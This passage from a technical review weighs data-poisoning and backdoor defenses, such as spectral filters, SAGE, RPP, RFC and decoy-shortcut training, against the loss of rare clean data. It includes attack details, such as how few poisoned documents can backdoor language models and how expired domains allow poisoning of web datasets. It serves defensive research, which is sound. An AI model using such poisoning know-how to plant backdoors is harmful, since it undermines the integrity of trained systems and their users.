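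With the same removal budget, SPECTRE deleted 122 of the 125 poisons and about 66 clean images, and the attack no longer worked. Improving the scores therefore helped far more than moving the cutoff could have. The range in which the older filter fails also depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern, the older filter caught only 19 of 500 poisons.

In the rows with 62 and 125 poisons, the filtered model was more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. With 125 poisons, deleting clean images raised the poison's share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, which seems too little to explain a 21-point increase in attack success.

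Some of the increase is probably chance. Hayase and colleagues retrained only one model per setting, and attack success sometimes fell even though the filter had removed no poison. In a test that divided 125 poisons among three different pixels, it fell from 61.6% to 34.8%. The evidence is firmer that the filter deleted only clean images and left a working backdoor in place.

### Putting a price on each mistake

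Suppose a filter deletes every example with a score above a cutoff *t*. Let *m* be the expected number of poisons and *R*(*t*) the recall at that cutoff. For each group *g* of clean examples, let *n_g* be its size and *F_g*(*t*) its false positive rate. If each surviving poison costs *c_p* and each deleted clean example from group *g* costs *c_g*, the expected cost is

*C*(*t*) = *c_p* · *m* · (1 − *R*(*t*)) + Σ_g *c_g* · *n_g* · *F_g*(*t*)

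Lowering the cutoff reduces the first term and increases the second. The penalty *c_g* can differ between groups because removing one ordinary truck example may barely affect a model, while a rare one may have no substitute in the data.

As an illustration, take 49,000 common clean examples, 500 rare clean examples and 500 poisons. Suppose their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0, 1 and 3. A surviving poison costs 50 and a common clean example costs 1. The last two columns give the total cost if a rare clean example costs 1 or 20:

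| Cutoff | Common examples lost | Rare examples lost | Poisons left | Cost (rare = 1) | Cost (rare = 20) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 7,774 (15.9%) | 250 (50.0%) | 11 | 8,593 | 13,343 |
| 1.5 | 3,274 (6.7%) | 154 (30.9%) | 33 | 5,098 | 8,029 |
| 2.0 | 1,115 (2.3%) | 79 (15.9%) | 79 | 5,160 | 6,668 |
| 2.5 | 304 (0.6%) | 33 (6.7%) | 154 | 8,051 | 8,686 |
| 3.0 | 66 (0.1%) | 11 (2.3%) | 250 | 12,578 | 12,794 |

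Of these cutoffs, 1.5 causes the least total harm if losing any clean example is equally harmful, but 2.0 causes the least if losing a rare clean example is 20 times as harmful as losing any other.

A single cutoff gives rare and common examples very different false positive rates, because rare examples have higher scores. At a cutoff of 2.0, the filter deletes 15.9% of the rare examples and 2.3% of the common ones, for an overall rate of 2.4%. Raising the cutoff lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them. Rare examples are about three times as likely as common ones to be deleted at a cutoff of 1.0, and 17 times as likely at 3.0.

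Different prices imply different cutoffs. If an example has probability *p* of being poison, deleting it lowers the expected cost when *p* · *c_p* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *c_g*, which means

*p* > *c_g* / (*c_p* + *c_g*)

With the values assigned above to missed poison and lost data, the defender should delete a common example if it has more than a 2% chance of being poison, but a rare one only if the chance is above 29%. Using separate cutoffs requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Attackers can also exploit them, because mislabeled poison can fall into the rare group, where the cutoff is more lenient.

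SAGE, the filter from Han and colleagues, deletes an image if its estimated probability of being poisoned is at least 0.5. If the estimates were accurate, this cutoff would suit a defender who considered losing a clean image exactly as bad as keeping a poisoned one. Most defenders would probably consider keeping a poisoned image worse and choose a lower cutoff. But SAGE bases its estimates on only 22 verified images, so they may be far from the true probabilities.

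### How much poison can remain

The cost formula weights every surviving poison equally, but attack success doesn't fall at a steady rate as poisons are removed. In Hayase and colleagues' models trained without a filter, cutting the number of poisons from 500 to 250 lowered attack success by only 5 percentage points, while cutting it from 62 to 31 lowered attack success by 26 points, to 7.5%.

Filtering showed a similar pattern in nine tests with other pairs of classes, each with 500 one-pixel poisons:

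- In three tests, the older spectral filter removed fewer than 300 poisons, and the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time.
- In three tests, it removed between 397 and 423, and the attack succeeded 36% to 68% of the time.
- In three tests, it removed at least 459, and the attack succeeded at most 4.4% of the time.

A filter can miss some poison and still stop an attack. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, 57 of 250 poisoned examples survived, but attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

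A more realistic cost formula would replace the first term with *c_a* · *A*(*k*), where *k* is the number of surviving poisons, *A*(*k*) is how often an attack with that many poisons succeeds, and *c_a* is the cost of a successful attack. Once *k* is low enough for the attack to fail, deleting more examples only loses clean data. But *A* depends on the trigger, the model and the classes involved, and a defender who hasn't identified the attack can't measure it.

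Han and colleagues found that even 50% recall, which misses half the poisons, might be enough in some cases. In their Tiny ImageNet test, SAGE removed an average of 126 of the 250 poisons, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. They suggest that the attack works only if a large enough fraction of its poisons survives filtering.

This evidence is weak because it compares 6 successes in 20 runs with 2 in 20. If SAGE had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Results for other filters also show how noisy the measure is. Attack success rose to 50% with Meta-Sift, which removed only about three poisons, and stayed at 30% with EPIC, which removed 87.

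### Rare poison in very large datasets

Partial recall is less reassuring if an attack needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents, like the 250 in Souly and colleagues' tests on language models. An attacker who expects filtering can plant more to compensate. A filter with 90% recall leaves 250 of 2,500 poisoned documents, but it needs 99% recall to leave only 250 of 25,000. Fewer than 250 might also be enough for an attack to work.

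The amount of clean data lost, by contrast, grows with the dataset. With 250 poisons in 10 million documents, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% deletes about 100,000 clean documents. Even if the filter caught all 250 poisons, only about one deleted document in 400 would be poison. For half to be poison, the false positive rate would have to be 0.0025%, or one clean document in 40,000.

Filters don't delete at random. Losing a random 1% of the documents might do little harm, but the 100,000 documents a filter removes could be everything the dataset contains in a less common language.

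The numbers are similar for image datasets. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset linked to. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would delete about 4 million clean images, so at most 1% of the images it deleted would be poisoned.

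### Cutoffs calibrated on trusted data

A defender who can't estimate ε or the harm from missed poison can instead limit the false positive rate. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as catching as many backdoored examples as possible while flagging at most a share α of clean ones. Its method checks inputs to a trained model instead of training data, but the same approach works for a poison filter. The defender scores a sample of trusted clean examples and chooses a cutoff that would flag few of them.

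Calibrating the threshold limits only how much clean data is lost. Xian and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the backdoored data, nobody can prove how much of it a detector will catch.

Lin and colleagues calibrate RPP this way. RPP flags images with unusually low scores. To set the cutoff, they sort the scores of *n* trusted images in ascending order and take the one at position α(*n* + 1), rounded up to a whole number. With α = 0.05 and *n* = 100, the cutoff is the sixth-lowest score.

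If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among theirs. The chance that its score is no higher than the sixth-lowest trusted score is therefore 6/101, or 5.9%. Lin and colleagues give a slightly looser bound of α + 1/(*n* + 1), which is 6.0%.

This rate is an average over all the trusted samples the defender might have drawn. Lin and colleagues state their theorem as if it held for each particular sample, but their proof uses the variation in the rate between samples. For *n* = 100, the standard deviation is 2.3 percentage points, and about one sample in 20 gives a false positive rate above 10%.

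Xian and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for the sample that the defender actually has. It applies only if

α > √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

With δ = 0.05, the lowest possible α is 13.6% for 100 trusted examples and 4.3% for 1,000, the default. These limits are conservative, because a defender who flags only examples that look more suspicious than all 100 trusted ones will have a false positive rate below 3.0% with 95% probability.

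However, small trusted samples can't guarantee very low false positive rates. Even the strictest cutoff based on *n* trusted examples removes an average of 1/(*n* + 1) of the clean data, or about 1% for 100 examples. To lose no more than 250 clean documents out of 10 million on average, a defender would need about 40,000 trusted documents.

### Why measured rates exceed the bound

With α = 0.05 and *n* = 100, RPP's false positive rate should average no more than 6%. But it reached 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet in Lin and colleagues' main tests, and 36.6% with a different network. An unlucky trusted sample can't plausibly explain this, because fewer than one sample in a billion would give a rate of 31% if the theorem's assumptions held.

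Lin and colleagues don't directly explain the gap, but they report a separate test of the bound. They set aside 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, drew the trusted sample from these and measured the false positive rate on the rest. Over 300 repetitions with *n* = 100, they give a 95th percentile of 4.0% to 5.5%, depending on the imbalance of the training data. In theory it should be about 10%, so these figures look more like averages. In any case, the trusted and tested images came from the same pool, so the test met the theorem's main assumption by design.

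The trusted images in the main tests may not have had the same mix of classes as the training data, but the paper doesn't make this clear. When Lin and colleagues used trusted images with the same imbalance as the training data, the false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 13.7% across five datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, the highest rate was 4.7%, compared with 31.2% in the main tests. This suggests that much of the gap came from a difference between the trusted and training images.

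The right cutoff depends heavily on the training data. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it was around 0.5 for balanced data and around 0.001 for an imbalance ratio of 200. Using the 0.5 cutoff on the imbalanced data could flag a large share of the clean images.

Class mix can't be the whole explanation, because with one network the false positive rate was 18.3% even on balanced CIFAR-10. Another possible cause is that RPP's model has already trained on the images being inspected, but not on the trusted ones. Its predictions are probably more stable for images it has seen, and RPP treats stable predictions as a sign of poison. If so, the bound could fail even when the trusted images have the right mix of classes.

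### Why an average guarantee doesn't protect small groups

Even when the bound holds, it limits only the overall false positive rate. If a group makes up 1.2% of the clean data, a filter could delete all of it and 4.8% of everything else, and the overall rate would be 5.9%, still within a limit of 6%. Under that limit, a filter could completely delete any group that makes up less than 6% of the clean data.

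A defender could calibrate a separate cutoff for each group, using only trusted examples from that group. But a small random sample may contain only one example from a rare group, and calibrating on one trusted example can't guarantee a false positive rate below 50%. To get 100 trusted examples from a group that makes up 1.2% of the data, the defender would have to check about 8,300 randomly chosen examples.

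## Filters designed to spare atypical data

A filter with a separate cutoff for each group may still score a waterbird on land by comparing it with waterbirds on water. A filter can instead compare each example only with others from its own group, so that a land background no longer makes a waterbird unusual.

### Searching each subgroup separately

*Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter of this kind, called Robust Fair Classification (RFC), for classifiers that have to treat groups of people equally. The paper mainly measures equal treatment by comparing how often qualified members of each group receive a positive prediction.

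The defender must know which group each training example belongs to and must have some clean validation data. RFC then works in rounds:

1. It takes each group within each class, such as women with high incomes, and finds the direction along which those examples vary most.
2. It proposes two sets for deletion from each subgroup: the most extreme 10% at one end of that direction and the most extreme 10% at the other.
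3. For each proposed set, it trains a new classifier without that set and scores it on the validation data.
4. It deletes the set whose removal gave the best score.

The first two steps apply the idea behind spectral signatures inside each subgroup. RFC treats the two ends separately because a cluster of poison should lie at only one of them. With two classes and two groups, RFC trains eight classifiers in every round. This takes little compute for the linear models that Xu and colleagues used but would take a lot for a large neural network.

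The validation score is

accuracy − 3 · Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ − τ)

where gⱼ measures how far group *j* is from equal treatment and τ is the tolerated amount. A classifier with 80% accuracy and one group 4 points over the limit scores 0.80 − 3 · 0.04 = 0.68.

This check is the main protection for rare data, since deleting useful examples should lower the score. But it is unreliable for small groups. If the validation data contains only 20 qualified members of a group, one changed prediction moves the group's rate by 5 points, which can change the score by up to 0.15. The published algorithm also deletes the best candidate for deletion in every round, even if doing so makes the classifier worse.

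Xu and colleagues prove that the scores favor poison when it lies far enough from the clean data. If a subgroup has *K* times as many clean examples as poisons, and the poison's center is γσ from theirs, the average squared score of the poison is higher by at least

((K − 1)/(K + 1) · γ² − (K + 1)) · σ²

This is positive only when the distance exceeds 3.7σ for *K* = 10 and 10.2σ for *K* = 100. As with spectral signatures, distant clean examples can score just as high. If the defender groups people by sex, only the validation check protects a small cluster of unusual women.

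### Results on census and criminal records

To test RFC, Xu and colleagues designed F-Attack, which plants examples that a fair classifier fits badly. These examples lie fairly close to others with the same label, which helps them pass ordinary filters, but they can lie far from others in the same subgroup. A variant keeps the poison near the center of its subgroup to evade RFC.

The table shows results on the Adult dataset, where the classifier predicts whether a person has a high income. The attacker added poison equal to 15% of the clean data. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the difference, in percentage points, between how often qualified men and qualified women received a positive prediction. The goal was a gap below 5 points. SEVER is a filter that looks for unusual gradients across the whole dataset.

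| Attack | No defense | SEVER | RFC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.7 / 3.7 | 81.2 / 4.0 | 81.1 / 4.1 |
| F-Attack, poison marked female | 68.6 / 4.7 | 76.5 / 4.8 | 80.0 / 3.7 |
| F-Attack, poison marked male | 77.5 / 22.1 | 75.5 / 9.1 | 79.5 / 5.3 |
| F-Attack, designed to evade RFC | 78.8 / 24.0 | 76.5 / 7.3 | 80.2 / 5.5 |

RFC kept accuracy within about two points of the unpoisoned model's and came close to the fairness goal. It had no clear advantage against simpler attacks. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, accuracy was 79.6% with RFC and 80.0% with no defense.

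The results on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, are less convincing. With 15% poison, accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 67.6% with RFC and from 63.0% to 67.6% without a defense. An undefended model trained without poison reached only 65.6%, so some of these differences are probably noise. Xu and colleagues report no error ranges.

COMPAS would have been a good test of how RFC treats a small group, because it has far fewer Hispanic defendants than white or Black ones. But Xu and colleagues planted poison only in the two larger groups. They also don't report how many clean examples RFC deleted from any group, so the evidence that it spares atypical data is indirect.

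### Training for fairness and robustness together

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an earlier method, also relies on trusted validation data but doesn't delete any examples. It trains a classifier alongside two other networks. One learns to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. The other learns to distinguish training examples, paired with the classifier's predictions, from validation examples, paired with trusted labels. The classifier learns to predict the given labels while making both of the other networks' tasks difficult. If poison distorts its predictions, they no longer resemble the trusted labels, and training pushes them back. FR-Train also uses the second network's output to give suspicious examples less weight.

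Roh and colleagues compared this with handling the two problems one after the other. They first used a method called RML, which learns a weight for each example from clean validation data, and then applied one of three fairness methods. They did this on three datasets after flipping 10% of the labels. Compared with using the fairness method alone on the same poisoned data, adding RML had these effects across the nine combinations:

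- Accuracy and fairness both improved in two.
- Both got worse in two.
- One improved and the other got worse in five.

In the worst case, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.9%. The experiment shows that cleaning data first doesn't reliably help a fairness method. But RML changes weights rather than deleting examples, so a poison filter might behave differently.

FR-Train's advantage varied by dataset. Fairness here is the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 means the rates are equal. On poisoned Adult data, FR-Train reached 80.9% accuracy and a fairness ratio of 0.85, better on both measures than any combination with RML. On poisoned COMPAS data, it reached 67.0% and 0.85, but one of the fairness methods did about as well, at 67.1% and 0.84, with no protection against poison. FR-Train's average accuracy on COMPAS over ten random seeds was lower, at 65.3%.

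FR-Train also did worse than RFC in Xu and colleagues' tests. With 15% poison on the Adult dataset, its accuracy was 72.2% to 77.4%, compared with 79.5% to 80.2% for RFC. Roh and colleagues had designed FR-Train for flipped labels, not for the stronger attacks in those tests.

Trusted labels with ordinary mistakes may be good enough for FR-Train, as long as the attacker didn't choose the mistakes. Roh and colleagues paid online workers 3 cents per answer to guess people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and averaged up to 11 answers for each person. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a simple trained model, which was right 80% of the time on Adult and 66% on COMPAS. Using the true labels instead raised FR-Train's accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

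### Verified examples from every class

SAGE, the filter that compares every image with a few verified ones, can remove many more clean images depending on which verified images it uses. Han and colleagues compared verified clean images spread evenly across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with images picked at random. SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images with even coverage, but about 1,500 to 2,200 with random picks, or 3% to 4% of all clean images, even when it caught less poison. Their main results imply a higher loss with even coverage than in this comparison, about 350 to 505 clean images for the same attacks, and they don't explain the difference.

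The formula for SAGE's score explains why coverage matters. The estimated probability that image *i* is poison is

Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and verified image *j*, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is poison and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ, which SAGE learns in advance, was about 13 in one of Han and colleagues' tests.

Suppose a clean image has a similarity of 0.5 to the two verified clean images from its own class, 0.1 to the other 18 clean ones, and 0.3 to the two verified poisons. Its score is 0.07, so SAGE keeps it. Now suppose none of the 20 verified clean images comes from its class, and its similarity to all of them is 0.1. Its score rises to 0.57, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so SAGE deletes it. A defender who picks 20 clean images at random from ten equal classes will miss 1.2 classes on average.

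The same problem can occur within a class. In the backdoored Waterbirds dataset, about 5% of the clean waterbirds are on land. If the defender verifies two random waterbirds, the chance that at least one is on land is only 10%. The defender would have to verify about 57 to raise that chance to 95%. Balance across classes therefore doesn't guarantee that SAGE will spare minority subgroups, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

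Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest building trusted sets that are balanced across groups. They expect this to be difficult because the defender has to find enough minority examples while keeping poison out.

Poison is especially hard to keep out of verified clean data when its labels are correct, since professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned, and the annotators approve every clean image and 86% of the poisoned ones. An approved image then has about a 9% chance of being poison. The two verified images that SAGE uses from that class would include at least one poison about 17% of the time, and a set of ten would include at least one about 60% of the time. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which five defenses that rely on trusted data failed when less than 1% of that data was poison.

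Han and colleagues assume that a forensic expert examines each image closely, which is more realistic for a few dozen images than for thousands. But they didn't test SAGE with a poison wrongly marked as clean. SAGE also needs some confirmed poisons, and an attacker might evade it by making the poisons less like one another.

### Methods that amplify minorities

A developer could keep the filter and try to make up for its effects by giving minority examples more influence in training. Several methods do this without group labels. Just Train Twice trains a deliberately limited first model, then repeats the examples that model got wrong when training a second. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated them 100 times in their main tests on Waterbirds and 50 times in those on CelebA. GEORGE finds clusters within each class and treats them as groups, then trains a second model to reduce the loss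 of whichever group has the highest loss.

Both methods amplify poison along with the minorities:

| Method and dataset | Attack | Poisons amplified | Attack success | Attack success without amplifying poison |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | backdoor | 98.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | subpopulation | 98.2% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | gradient matching | 100% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
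| Just Train Twice, CelebA | backdoor | 99.9% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | backdoor | 98.5% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

For the subpopulation attack, success means the relative loss of accuracy in the targeted group. In the last column, the poison stays in the training data, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prevented the method from amplifying it. The gradient-matching difference is weak evidence because it is only 3 successes in 15 compared with 2 in 15, but the other differences are large.

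Just Train Twice repeats the flagged images. By a rough calculation for the first row, this raises the poison from 1.0% to about 11% of the dataset and the waterbirds on land from 1.2% to about 12%.

Repeating the images fewer times did not solve the problem. With 20 repetitions instead of 100, the backdoor succeeded 66.6% of the time and worst-group accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.3%. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

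The risk is smaller when there is very little poison. In a subpopulation attack on CelebA with 0.1% poison, or about 160 images, Just Train Twice achieved a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 43.3% for ordinary training. The attack lowered accuracy in the targeted group by only 1.7%. With 2% poison, it lowered accuracy in that group by 46.8%, and worst-group accuracy was 48.2%, almost as low as with ordinary training. Amplification can therefore be a good choice for developers who are confident that poison is very rare, but few could be.

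### Combining a filter with amplification

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried to get both benefits by running EPIC and Just Train Twice on the backdoored Waterbirds data. EPIC first flagged suspicious images. Just Train Twice then repeated the images that its restrained model got wrong, except those EPIC had flagged. The researchers stopped EPIC at three points to vary how many images it flagged.

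Without EPIC, worst-group accuracy was close to what a perfect filter, one that flagged only the poison, would allow, but the attack often succeeded. Running EPIC for longer lowered both attack success and worst-group accuracy. By the time attack success fell below 1%, worst-group accuracy had dropped by more than 35 points. A perfect filter would have kept attack success below 1% and worst-group accuracy above 80%. Overall accuracy stayed above 80% in every version, so it was a poor indicator of the drop in worst-group accuracy.

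The combination failed because EPIC couldn't separate the poison from the minority images, just as it couldn't when it ran alone. An image of a waterbird on land loses most of the benefit of Just Train Twice if it isn't repeated, even if it stays in the data. A filter with better scores might do much better, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested only EPIC, on one dataset and with one attack.

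Research on other defenses also suggests that two methods may work well separately but not together. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, explain that a later defense can undermine an earlier one by removing a weakness that the earlier one uses or by overriding its changes. For example, training a model against manipulated inputs can suppress a watermark, in this case a harmless backdoor that the developer planted earlier to prove ownership of the model.

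A common rule is to combine defenses that act at different stages, such as one before training and one during it. Duddu and colleagues tested how well this rule predicted which combinations would work, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The rule scored 40% on eight combinations from earlier research and 36% on 30 new ones. A method based on the two kinds of conflict scored 90% and 86%.

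A filter can remove minority images that Just Train Twice needs, and Just Train Twice can amplify any poison that the filter missed. Running them at different stages doesn't prevent either problem. Duddu and colleagues list four papers that combine robustness to poison with group fairness, and all four build both goals into one optimization problem. FR-Train takes a similar approach.

### Keeping suspicious examples

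A defender can also lower a suspicious example's weight instead of deleting it, which keeps some of its information. In Roh and colleagues' tests, RML's weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy on poisoned data by 1.5 to 5.0 points without any fairness method. Weights also contributed to FR-Train's success. Without them, its accuracy on poisoned COMPAS data fell from 67.0% to 62.4%.

But lower weights don't help a filter distinguish rare data from poison. If a filter gave a weight of 0.2 to both the 56 images of waterbirds on land and the 48 poisons in the Waterbirds dataset, the bird images would count as about 11 examples and the poisons as about 10. This preserves more of the rare data's influence than deletion would, but it also leaves the attacker some influence.

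A defense can also discard only the labels of suspect images and still train on the images themselves, as DBD does. This removes the wrong labels that some attacks rely on. DBD reduced accuracy only slightly in Zhao and Wressnegger's test on poisoned data. But in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 was 70.1% with DBD and 91.2% with ordinary training. Rare data may also depend more on its labels, since a model would probably guess "landbird" for an unlabeled waterbird on land.

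When the label is wrong, correcting it is better still. If an image of a stop sign with a sticker is relabeled "stop", the model learns from it to ignore the sticker. Relabeling doesn't stop clean-label attacks, because their labels are already correct. Automatic relabeling could also change the correct labels of rare examples, for the same reasons that filters delete them.

Human reviewers could check the images that a filter flags and restore the clean ones, but this is practical only if there are few to check. In the gradient-matching test at the lowest strength, SAGE flagged about 840 images and EPIC about 19,400. At the rates Roh and colleagues paid, 11 opinions on each image would cost about $280 for SAGE's list and $6,400 for EPIC's.

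Reviewers could easily spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit", but clean-label poison is harder to detect. If they missed 86% of the 482 poisons that SAGE caught in that test, they would put about 415 of them back into the training data. They might do better if they knew the filter had flagged the images, but they would need a stricter rule than restoring every image that looks normal.

### Separating the trigger during training

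The decoy-shortcut method trains on all the data, so the defender doesn't have to decide which examples to remove. It adds a small branch alongside the main network and trains the two together. A simple trigger is easier for the small branch to learn than the varied appearance of a class, so the branch tends to learn the backdoor first. After training, the defender discards the branch and keeps the main network.

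The branch also learns some easy clean images at first, and discarding it would lose that knowledge. To prevent this, the method combines the predictions of the branch and the main network during training and gives more weight to the less certain one. The main network therefore still has to learn a clean image when the branch is already confident about it. Other loss terms push the two toward different representations and predictions, which keeps the backdoor out of the main network.

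*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that this usually reduced attack success to about 1% or less. The defense lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. Ten other defenses lowered it by 3.9 to 21.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 23.9 on GTSRB.

The paper also gives accuracy for nine rare classes in GTSRB, each with less than 0.8% of the training images. Their average accuracy was 88.5% for a model trained on poisoned data with the defense and 89.0% for a model trained on clean data. Three classes lost 5 to 7 points, three gained 1 to 10, and three stayed at 100%. In a class with 60 test images, 5 points is three images, so the individual changes may be noise. The results give no sign that the method lowers accuracy on rare classes in general, although the paper doesn't report results for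 minority subgroups within classes.

In the class-by-class results for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell most in class 0, the attacker's target, from 90.8% to 84.4%. No other class lost more than 3 points. The branch may have learned some genuine features of the target class along with the trigger.

The method also works less well when little of the data is poisoned. In the paper's tests with 1% poison, weak triggers were harder to distinguish from easy clean features, so the branch kept some clean knowledge and the main network became less accurate. Most of the tests used 10% poison, far more than many attackers could plant.

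How well the defense works can also depend on the size of the branch. WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image, succeeded 1.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 when the branch had two blocks of layers, but 82% of the time with one block and 80% with three. The paper suggests adjusting the branch for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success to find the right size.
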